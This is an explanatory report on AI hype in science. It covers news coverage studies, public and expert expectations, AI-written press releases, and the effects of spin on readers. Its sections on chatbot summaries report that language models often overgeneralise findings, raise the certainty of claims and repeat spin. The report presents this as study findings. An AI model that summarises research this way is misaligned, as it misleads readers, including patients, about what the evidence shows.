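Each prediction came with a qualification, but a "maybe" does little to correct the impression that "cure cancer" leaves. Altman's and Hassabis's qualifications mostly express uncertainty about how far and how fast AI will progress. Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, discusses what would still slow research if AI were extremely capable, including the pace of experiments, shortages of data and the rules for testing on people.

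Amodei also argues that clinical trials might speed up if drugs worked better. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs help only a little, and researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The statistical reasoning is sound, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it, other things being equal. But a stronger drug doesn't make a slow disease progress faster, and it can still have a rare side effect that appears only in a large trial. Researchers will follow each patient in the Phase III trial of rentosertib for a year, however well the drug works.

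Thomas Wolf, a physicist by training and co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, answered Amodei in March 2025. Wolf doubted that models that excel at answering questions would produce a century of progress in a decade. He argued that great scientists ask questions that nobody has thought to ask or that contradict what everyone believes, whereas current methods were producing "yes-men on servers". The later proofs weaken this objection a little, since OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture when most mathematicians thought it was true, though people had posed the question long before.

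A paper on OpenAI's website argues that the body has become "readable, writable, and computable". It cites the fall in the cost of reading a human genome, from roughly $3 billion to a few hundred dollars. Cheap sequencing has been very useful, but it did not reverse the decline in drug research productivity that Scannell described.

The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist known for research on AI in healthcare, who considers himself a Demis Hassabis "superfan". The dispute isn't simply between people who like AI and people who don't.

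It is too early to say the predictions have failed. The decade Hassabis mentioned runs to about 2035, and the period Amodei described may have barely begun. Shorter forecasts are easier to judge. In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026.

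## How reporters and language models retell the findings

Most people read a news story about a journal article or company announcement rather than the original, and more and more of them ask a chatbot for a summary. The evidence only partly supports reporters' reputation for hyping AI. The language models behind chatbots make some of the mistakes people have long blamed on reporters.

### Uncritical or cautious?

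In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford studied how British news outlets covered AI and linked nearly 60% of the articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In a companion analysis, the team argued that the coverage led readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem".

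In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen summarized the research in 2024 and found the same pattern elsewhere. Canadian reporters treated AI more as business news than as science, and seldom reported critics' views. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of AI news, most of which had found a strong increase in coverage and "largely positive evaluations". Nielsen finds that industry leads the coverage as a whole and that its tone is generally positive. Many computer scientists complain instead that reporters are obsessed with killer robots, and Nielsen accepts that there are plenty of such stories.

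Two newer studies found more caution. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles that dealt with AI in their title or first paragraph. The articles appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Three trained graduate students coded them for 40 features, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whether the article used hype language, such as comparing AI to the mastery of fire. Agreement among the coders was generally good.

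Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Most articles contained no hype language. Any hype usually took up a sentence or two and was connected to someone in industry with a stake in the product. Reporters more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, and only five mentioned mass job losses.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes the other study, by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen. They analysed *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian paper *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. The main recurring way of talking about AI was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will affect everyone but nobody knows how. All three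 newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães says this "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook", because treating AI as inevitable suits the companies that sell it.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of newspapers, which made a large difference even within Vicsek and colleagues' sample.

| Newspaper | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
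|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

The *Journal* published almost half of the articles, so it accounts for most of the overall lead of benefits over costs. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs. The more business papers a sample included, the more positive its coverage would look.

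Timing probably matters too. In the three American papers, coverage of AI rose from 2016 to a peak in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023. Brennen's team studied British news while interest was still rising. Vicsek and colleagues studied a lull, when reporters had old promises to check. In July 2021, for example, *The New York Times* asked what had happened to IBM's Watson and called it "a sobering example" of technological hype. Studies of the news after ChatGPT differ on whether risks or benefits got more attention. None of the work described here covers the discoveries that AI companies announced in 2025 and 2026.

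The studies also measured different things. Brennen's team counted where stories came from, but a story about a product launch can still be scathing. Most of the studies in Brause's review were about tone. Vicsek and colleagues use a stricter definition from sociology, which requires both grand language and rising coverage. The year they studied did not qualify as a period of hype, partly because the newspapers published fewer articles about AI than in 2019. But 155 of their 208 articles (75%) cited someone from a company, so industry was at least as prominent as in the British study, even without hype.

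Unlike the Cardiff team's study of health news, none of these studies compared an article's claims with the evidence. An article with a sober tone can still repeat an inflated accuracy score, and "breakthrough" is a fair word for some of the proofs of 2026. Research was also a small part of the coverage. In the American sample, for example, only 16% of articles mentioned a medical benefit of AI. The studies are therefore better evidence about the general tone of AI news than about how accurately reporters retell a particular finding.

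### Who gets to speak

An article's tone varied even more with its sources than with the newspaper that published it. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article cited people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, such as its developers or sellers.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
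| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

They counted university researchers as having a stake if the article was about a system those researchers were building. This matters in science news because the obvious person to call about a new result is the scientist who produced it. A reporter who avoids company spokespeople can still hear only from people who want the result to look good.

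These figures don't show that adding an independent source would change a story's tone by 25 points. A story about a new tool that works will naturally quote the people who made it, while a story about police surveillance may not. The bottom row also includes articles that cited nobody, some of which may be opinion columns. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

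### What medical news leaves out

News stories about medical trials usually get the main conclusion right but leave out what a reader would need to judge it. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* examined 50 stories from 34 news organisations. Some left out the studies' limitations, only 10 (20%) mentioned the researchers' conflicts of interest, and 19 (38%) gave any statistics on uncertainty. Only four stories met all the paper's criteria, and three met none.

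The missing statistics are probably the least serious of these gaps. Few readers can use a p-value, and a reporter can say in ordinary words that a result is uncertain. But readers often can't spot a conflict of interest unless the reporter discloses it. The conflict is obvious when a company praises its own model, but a professor's title doesn't show that the professor owns shares in a start-up. The 20% figure may make reporters look worse than they are, because some trials may have had no conflict to report and the study does not appear to count those separately. An older study it cites, from 2000, found that reporters disclosed the conflicts of experts quoted in news about drugs 39% of the time.

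In the seven stories that got the conclusion wrong, the changes were often small. The text of one story said that a supplement "might" prevent heart problems, but the headline said that it did. Another story said that patients were less likely to die, when the finding was that they lived longer without their disease returning. A third said that a treatment had ended the need for maintenance drugs, when it had only reduced that need.

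### How chatbots broaden a conclusion

Language models make similar changes when they summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, LLaMA and Claude. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

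The researchers counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if, unlike the original, it turned a finding about particular people or conditions into a general statement, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into advice.

| Change | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
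| Particular to general | At two weekly doses, dulaglutide controlled young diabetics' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
| Description to advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Government communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" |

The sentence about coffee would mislead hardly anyone. The one about dulaglutide is worse because it omits the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo. It also calls the drug safe, although the conclusion it was summarising did not mention safety. Peters and Chin-Yee counted both sentences without judging whether the evidence justified a broader statement, and they accept that it sometimes does.

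The four models differed greatly. The next table shows the share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of each model's summaries of them, that had at least one broad conclusion.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

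The study's most quoted figure, 73%, is the difference between LLaMA's 93% and the 20% for the original abstracts. It is the worst result for any model with any wording of the request. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, exaggerated this result by saying that chatbots produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The researchers had measured how broad the conclusions were, and a broad conclusion can be accurate.

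Across the models, telling them not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.9, interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to thinking of a pink elephant because you are trying not to, but nobody has tested that explanation. Models may also simply write more firmly when told to be accurate.

#### The comparison with human writers

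Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 100 full articles with summaries written by people for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by ChatGPT and DeepSeek as in the human ones (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. The same mistake is easy to make with odds ratios in press-release research.

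This was a demanding comparison because the human writers were medical experts addressing other experts. It doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than a reporter on a deadline or a press officer who wants coverage. The models' instructions also didn't specify who would read the summary, and the test didn't include Claude, the model that was most careful with abstracts.

#### Spin that passes through

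A model can also repeat an overstatement that is already in the paper. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 cancer-trial abstracts that contained spin, and versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove it. In every trial, the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the main outcome.

In an earlier experiment, human experts had rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the abstract had spin. Each of the 22 models showed a larger effect. The effect persisted when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models rated the treatments from these versions, and scored them 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. Models rather than patients gave those ratings, so the ratings are only a rough guide to what a patient would think.

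When Yun and colleagues asked models whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but the average across all the models was 67%. A model that can recognise spin when asked can evidently still repeat it in a summary.

### What newer models do

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the results for their successors are mixed. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked people and two newer models to choose the best way to report a statistically significant finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as most people did. The models were choosing how to word one invented finding, and they may do something different with a real paper.

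*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a newsroom might ask for. The researchers told models to rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers as if reporting them in *The New York Times*. A separate model rated whether each new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. In a check with 129 people, its ratings matched the group's average view better than a typical member's did.

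| Largest model tested from each company | More certain | Less certain | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 30% |

GPT-5.4 toned findings down twice as often as it strengthened them, so we can no longer assume that a language model will exaggerate. Gemini still exaggerated half the time. Claude strengthened almost a third of the findings, although Claude models had stayed closest to the originals in the 2025 study. Both results can be true because a model can keep a claim's scope and still drop a "may", and asking for a newspaper's style may make this more likely.

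The results for OpenAI's models were less reassuring with longer texts. Belem and colleagues gave whole abstracts to five smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest in its family. The models altered the certainty of only 15 to 25% of the claims, but each raised it at least three times as often as it lowered it. This part of the study relied on a judging method that the researchers have not yet fully checked against human judgments.

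Human reporters seem to have done better with the same findings. Their news stories expressed a different level of certainty from the paper in 24% of cases, compared with 44 to 75% for the models. The comparison is loose, because the reporters could draw on whole papers and interviews and were not just rewriting a sentence.

Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together these instructions cut the share of altered findings in the newspaper task from 64% to 42%, with about as many findings weakened as strengthened. Asking for care had the opposite effect in 2025, but the models, task and wording were all different, so it isn't clear which of them explains the change.

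Language models rewrite some texts more than once, for instance when a chatbot summarises a press release that another model wrote. Nearly all the change in certainty came in the first rewriting for scientific findings, but it kept growing over later rewritings for sentences from X-ray reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of those sentences more certain after one rewriting and 40% after five.

There is less evidence on the models of late 2026, and it concerns a different task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases the systems cited an earlier paper as nearly answering the question, and in 34 of those they overstated what the paper covered. When the systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the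 34 claims. So current models still overstate research, but can usually detect the error when told to check. In this task, however, the overstatement works against hype, because exaggerating what the old paper covered makes the new one sound less original.

The 2025 rates are therefore out of date, but language models still overstate findings in their summaries. How much they overstate depends heavily on the model and on what the user asked for.

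### Press releases written by AI

Language models also write some of the press releases that reporters and other models then retell. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 537,413 corporate releases from January 2022 to September 2024, taken from three commercial services that distribute releases in the United States. They estimated that by the end of that period, a language model had written or substantially changed 23.8% of the sentences on Newswire and 16.5% of those on PRNewswire. On PRWeb, the share had levelled off at around 15% by early 2024.

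Their method estimates the mixture in a large collection without deciding who wrote any particular release. It compares the collection's vocabulary with that of human-written releases from before ChatGPT and of releases a model generated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, and now turns up in 2% of all new ones. If a quarter of the new sentences came from AI, that is the rate one would expect:

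0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

The real method combines the evidence from many words. To test it, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI text in known proportions. The method overestimated slightly, giving 22.6% for a set of Newswire releases in which the true figure was 20%. Correcting for that would lower the Newswire estimate from 23.8% to about 21%. But the method also misses AI text that a person has heavily edited, so the researchers regard their figures as a minimum.

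None of this shows that press releases have become more exaggerated. Liang and colleagues measured how much of the text AI wrote and did not compare the claims with any evidence. Press officers exaggerated long before they had chatbots, and one who uses GPT-5.4 to polish a release may produce a more cautious text. Most corporate releases also aren't about research findings, although science and technology releases had the highest AI share on the two services with a breakdown by topic, at 16.8% in late 2023. To find out whether AI makes releases worse, researchers would have to code the claims in releases written with and without it. The detection method can't separate the two groups because it doesn't work on a single text.

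The publisher's announcement of the study overstated the result. In a release carried in Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, Cell Press reported that "nearly a quarter of releases on these sites were AI generated". The study estimated the share of sentences, which was that high on only one of the three sites. The paper's introduction also gives "around 24%" for company press releases in general, so the press office was only partly to blame.

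## What overstated claims do to readers' expectations

Hype could make readers overestimate a single finding, expect too much of AI in science generally, or trust scientists less when a promise fails. Researchers have run good experiments on the first effect. The evidence on wider expectations comes mostly from surveys, which can't show whether hype caused them, and there is little evidence on trust.

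### Belief in a single finding

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, collected 30 widely shared news stories about drug treatments, all with spin in the headline and the text. They rewrote each story without the spin and hid the names of the drug and the news outlet. They recruited 900 people from Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, and randomly assigned each person one story, with or without the spin. The readers rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

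| What the story was about | Mean rating with spin | Mean rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Late-stage randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large effects. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read the version with spin would give the higher rating about seven times in ten.

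Specialists seem harder to mislead. In the earlier trial with cancer researchers, spin in an abstract raised their ratings by only 0.71 points. Chiu and colleagues report that the researchers rated trials with spin as less rigorous but were more interested in reading the full article. Boutron and colleagues suggest that experience protected the researchers, and that abstracts usually include the numbers needed to judge a claim.

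Boutron and colleagues both removed the spin from the news stories and added cautions, so the trials can't show how much each change mattered. When several stories with spin covered the same study, the researchers chose the one with the most, so a typical news story would probably mislead readers less. The readers were also not typical of the public. The team emailed more than 80,000 people to recruit 900, most of whom were women over 50. But more than half said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health, so they are the kind of people spin could harm.

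Even stories without spin left readers hopeful. After reading one about an animal or laboratory study, they still gave the treatment 5.8 out of 10, although the standard caution for such stories said that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are ever approved. That rating is far from "very unlikely", though it isn't the same as a 58% chance. Much of the optimism may come from the readers themselves, or from a news outlet's decision to cover the study. Readers would probably be just as optimistic about a story on an AI-designed molecule that has worked in mice.

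### How readers understand "may cause" and "linked to"

Readers make fewer distinctions between causal wordings than researchers do. Fradera (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which people judged how strongly various headlines implied that one thing causes another. They treated "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, followed by "can make" and "can increase", and then by "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with", which they did not consistently tell apart.

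Readers may still infer a cause from the weakest of these wordings. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) gave about 400 Americans statements about invented things, such as "Themaglin" and "Pneuben", so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. When people read that one thing was associated with a higher or lower risk or probability of the other, 82 to 94% chose the first as the cause of the second.

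In those experiments, people had to choose one thing or the other as the cause. Gershman and Ullman ran another with 100 people, who could also answer that the two things were not directly connected and that a third factor was involved. Most people still thought the first thing caused the second when the statement mentioned risk or probability. When it said only that the two were "associated", a slight majority chose the third factor, and 47% chose one of the two things as the cause.

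A press officer who changes "causes" to "is linked to a higher risk of" weakens the claim, but many readers will still take it as causal. *Communicating research findings* found that, for real topics, how causal a claim sounded was also related to what people already believed about the topic, though the study used a convenience sample and only three topics. A press officer can also add a caveat. In experiments by Bott and colleagues, caveats conveyed caution without noticeably reducing readers' interest.

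None of these experiments tested the wordings that matter most in AI research. Researchers could use the same method to test whether people understand "AI finds tumours in stored scans" differently from "AI finds tumours".

### What the public expects of AI

American surveys show little excitement about AI, whereas we would expect a lot if hype had convinced the public that AI was about to transform life for the better. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

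| Survey | More excited | More concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (different wording) | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Public concern about AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed since, despite three years of announcements about drugs, proofs and discoveries. The latest survey came before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's ART announcement. The survey question is also about daily life, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases but fears for their job could reasonably answer "more concerned".

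Americans who rate AI's benefits highly cite efficiency more often than medicine or science as their main reason. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and asked 687 of those who rated AI's benefits to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Only 13% mentioned improvements to health, medicine or scientific research, while 41% said that AI makes people more efficient. Respondents who didn't mention medicine may still expect medical benefits, because the question asked only for the main reason.

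People are also cautious about AI in their own care. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that at least eight in ten Americans wanted their doctor's office to tell them if it used AI to analyse scans, diagnose conditions or explain lab results. Patients may want to know this even if they trust the tool.

### What experts expect

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 56% of experts thought AI would be at least somewhat good for the United States over the following two decades, compared with 17% of the public. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that the survey covered 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024, and that medical care was among the subjects the two groups differed on most.

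Forecasts with dates and numbers show a similar difference. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, also included 1,022 members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that experts expected the share of physics, materials science and medicine papers that engage with AI to rise from 3% in 2022 to 30% in 2030. The public expected a smaller rise.

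In 2026 the panel also considered what might happen if AI progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a possible 10-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't be eradicated today. These forecasts assume rapid progress, so they don't show how likely the panel thinks such gains are.

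People who work with AI in medicine can be more sceptical. Lorenzini, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues (2024), in *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine*, analysed interviews with 30 doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others, mostly in Europe. A few described AI in extremely optimistic terms, but most criticised this "magical theory" of AI. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so views may have changed.

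Press releases may not have caused the gap in optimism between AI experts and the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it, and people who expected little of AI were less likely to choose it as a career. Without hype, the public might have been even less optimistic. To measure the effect of hype on expectations, researchers would have to show similar groups of people either overstated or accurate AI announcements, then ask what they expect AI to achieve and by when.

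### Whether hype lowers trust

Many scholars, including Intemann, warn that hype can damage trust in science. A reader who believes in a promised cure that never arrives may dismiss the next claim, even if the evidence for it is good. In 2013 the ethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik pointed out that this argument was common but little research had tested it.

*The hype effect* describes one of the few experiments on AI hype. In it, 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance, with varying amounts of hype. The amount of hype had little direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower credibility ratings to scientists, journalists and news sources, but the experiment did not randomly assign anxiety, so anxiety may not have caused the lower ratings.

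With about 62 people per segment, the experiment could have missed small effects. It also measured reactions to the video before any promise had time to fail, whereas Master and Resnik ask about disappointment, which may take years to develop. A better test would follow people from a bold announcement until its promise fails and compare them with similar people who had seen a more careful version.

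Americans view AI scientists less favourably than other scientists, and this seems to reflect fear that AI will do harm more than disappointment over broken promises. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists least favourably, mainly because they thought these scientists' work was causing unintended consequences.

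The claim that hype destroys public trust is plausible but unproven. Disappointment may matter more to funders and investors than to the public, because they follow a field closely and are more likely to remember the promises made about it.

### How promises attract money and people

Sociologists such as Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Harro van Lente have studied the effects that promises about technology have before anyone knows whether they will come true, in a field called the sociology of expectations. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the idea that exaggerated expectations can bring money into a field and change what its researchers work on.

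A promise can partly fulfill itself by attracting investment. Suppose a company promises that AI will halve the time it takes to find a drug. Some investors believe it, and others invest because they are afraid of missing out. The company uses the money to hire chemists and buy computing power, and rivals make similar promises to compete. More people are now working on the problem with better equipment, which makes success more likely.

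High expectations help a field most when a lack of money or people was holding it back. OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power to set 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and investors had paid for that computing power partly because they believed in what AI would do. But money can't make a drug work if the drug acts on the wrong protein.

The main defence of bold promises is that they can help bring about what they predict. Funders have to choose projects before anyone knows which will succeed, so a researcher who describes a risky idea too modestly may get no money. A shared goal can also persuade people to learn new skills and build equipment that would be useless if nobody else joined in.

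The objection is that hype draws money and people away from other work. If funders reward the boldest promise, a better project with a more cautious leader may lose out. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hype always benefits some people and harms others, and that some people are far better placed to spread it. Exaggerated fears can redirect money too. Löffler and colleagues cite a suggestion that alarm about quantum computers breaking today's encryption could steer funding towards new kinds of encryption.

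Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that vague promises last longer than precise ones. A company that promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time can keep attracting money because nobody can show that it has failed, as they could if it had promised a particular drug by a particular date. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". A vague promise can still come true, but outsiders have no good way to check progress towards it.

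#### The Gartner hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner popularised the hype cycle, a curve in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall as people become disillusioned, then recover gradually as they learn what the technology is good for. Investors and reporters often use the curve to describe where a technology stands.

The curve is a useful reminder that early excitement and later disappointment can both be excessive. But Belsunces Gonçalves cites researchers who call it a folk theory and others who criticise it as inaccurate and too simple. Some technologies never recover from disillusionment, and the curve can't be used to predict which will recover. An investor who believes in it too firmly may take a failure as a sign that success is coming.

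Excitement about AI doesn't fit a single curve either. Pew's surveys show that public excitement fell and then stayed low while AI's abilities grew quickly. Investors' excitement may have followed a different path.

### The AI funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s

The usual example of hype backfiring is the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply. Wilson writes that the early AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky referred to one in the 1970s, and the AI researcher James Hendler to one in the 1980s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote in a report on British AI research that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

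Hendler quotes Lighthill to explain why the American government cut its AI funding in the 1970s. The effects took five to ten years to appear because already approved projects continued. On this account, researchers in the 1980s suffered partly because of promises that others had made a decade earlier.

Hendler gives two other causes of the 1980s winter. Companies were successfully using expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but AI researchers "disowned" them and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. That made the field look less successful than it was. Computers that could run AI programs also became much cheaper, which upset the balance of power in research.

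Some historians doubt the standard story of an AI winter in the 1970s. Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there wasn't one, because the field as a whole kept growing. Even if Lighthill's criticism led to cuts in some places, it may not have caused a general collapse.

The episode shows that broken promises can give officials a reason to cut funding, but not that hype alone caused the cuts. Wilson still thinks realistic expectations are worth a modest setback to the field, because a sudden loss of interest would be much worse. But Wilson accepts that one careful researcher will hardly change public opinion. This makes restraint difficult, because a researcher who exaggerates can get a grant now, while the whole field suffers later.

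### Costs to patients, investors and policy

In 2008, researchers who had tested lithium in animals and a small number of patients claimed in their paper's title that it "delays progression" of the nerve disease ALS. Boutron and colleagues write that patients quickly began taking lithium, although there was too little evidence that it worked in people. Later research found no benefit. People with a fatal disease may reasonably take a chance on an unproven drug, but they need to know how uncertain its benefits are.

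BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI to find drugs, listed on the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022 at a valuation of about €1.5 billion. The next year, its eczema drug relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo in a Phase II trial, and the company announced that it would cut about half its staff. It left the exchange in 2025. Investors who thought AI had removed most of the usual risk had paid too much, though the failure doesn't prove that the company had misled anyone, since most drugs fail in Phase II.

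In 2008 the FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, based on a modest effect on tumour growth. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that a later trial did not show that the drug helped these women live longer, and that it exposed them to life-threatening side effects. The FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011. The main problem was that tumour growth was a poor proxy for survival, and hype may have had little to do with it. But the case shows the risk of regulators acting on a promising early result. Faster approval can also save lives when a drug works, so policy has to balance the risks of approving too early and too late.

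### When readers expect too little

Readers who have seen many overstated claims may start to dismiss sound ones. If nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail, someone who dismisses every early announcement will miss every drug that succeeds, yet can seem to have good judgement because they will be right 90% of the time.

There is some evidence that people discount AI results. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read short texts about advances in AI or in other science. In medicine, one group read about AI that detects cervical cancer in images, and the other read about an experimental ovarian cancer treatment still in preclinical tests. On average, people trusted the AI advance slightly less, by 0.23 standard deviations. The gap was much larger for language research (0.75) and for dating and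 relationships (1.22).

The texts described different advances, so the label "AI" can't explain the whole gap. In the dating texts, for instance, people read about either chatbot companions or the brain chemistry of love, and may have distrusted the chatbots for good reasons. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which people rated an article about universal basic income as less accurate when it was labeled as produced by AI. Neither experiment shows that hype caused the distrust, because people could distrust AI for many other reasons.

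A sensible doubt can also become outdated quickly. Anyone who concluded from OpenAI's false claim about Erdős problems in October 2025 that language models couldn't solve open problems was wrong by May 2026.

Experts may also have underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous problem. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed. One event can't prove that the 20% estimate was too low, but it is evidence that it was. These experts were already more optimistic about AI than the public.

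Low expectations can also do harm. Boutron and colleagues cite a study of British medical records, which found that patients became more likely to stop taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, after widespread news coverage of a dispute about them. The researchers estimated that this could lead to 2,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, though others have questioned that interpretation. A hospital that dismissed the MASAI trial of AI-assisted breast screening as more hype would miss a chance to find more cancers with less work.

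People may also underestimate AI because they stop noticing it once it works. Wilson points to spam filters, early search engines and software that makes old printed texts searchable, all of which use language technology. Wilson suggests that researchers should mention such examples to reporters, partly because they show how long useful technology can take to mature.

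## What has been tried to reduce overstatement

Changing the wording is the only remedy for exaggerated press releases that researchers have tested in a large randomised trial. The evidence for other remedies ranges from laboratory experiments to none, and hardly any have been tested on news about AI.

### Rewording real press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, got nine British press offices at universities, journals and funders to send in their health releases just before issuing them. They assigned 312 releases at random to four groups and suggested changes according to the group:

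- **Wording (64 releases).** Headlines and main claims should match the evidence. "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" was acceptable after an experiment, but an observational study called for "may increase" or "is associated with".
- **Caveat (79).** The release should state whether this kind of study can show that one thing causes another.
- **Both (80).**
- **Control (89).** The researchers suggested only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

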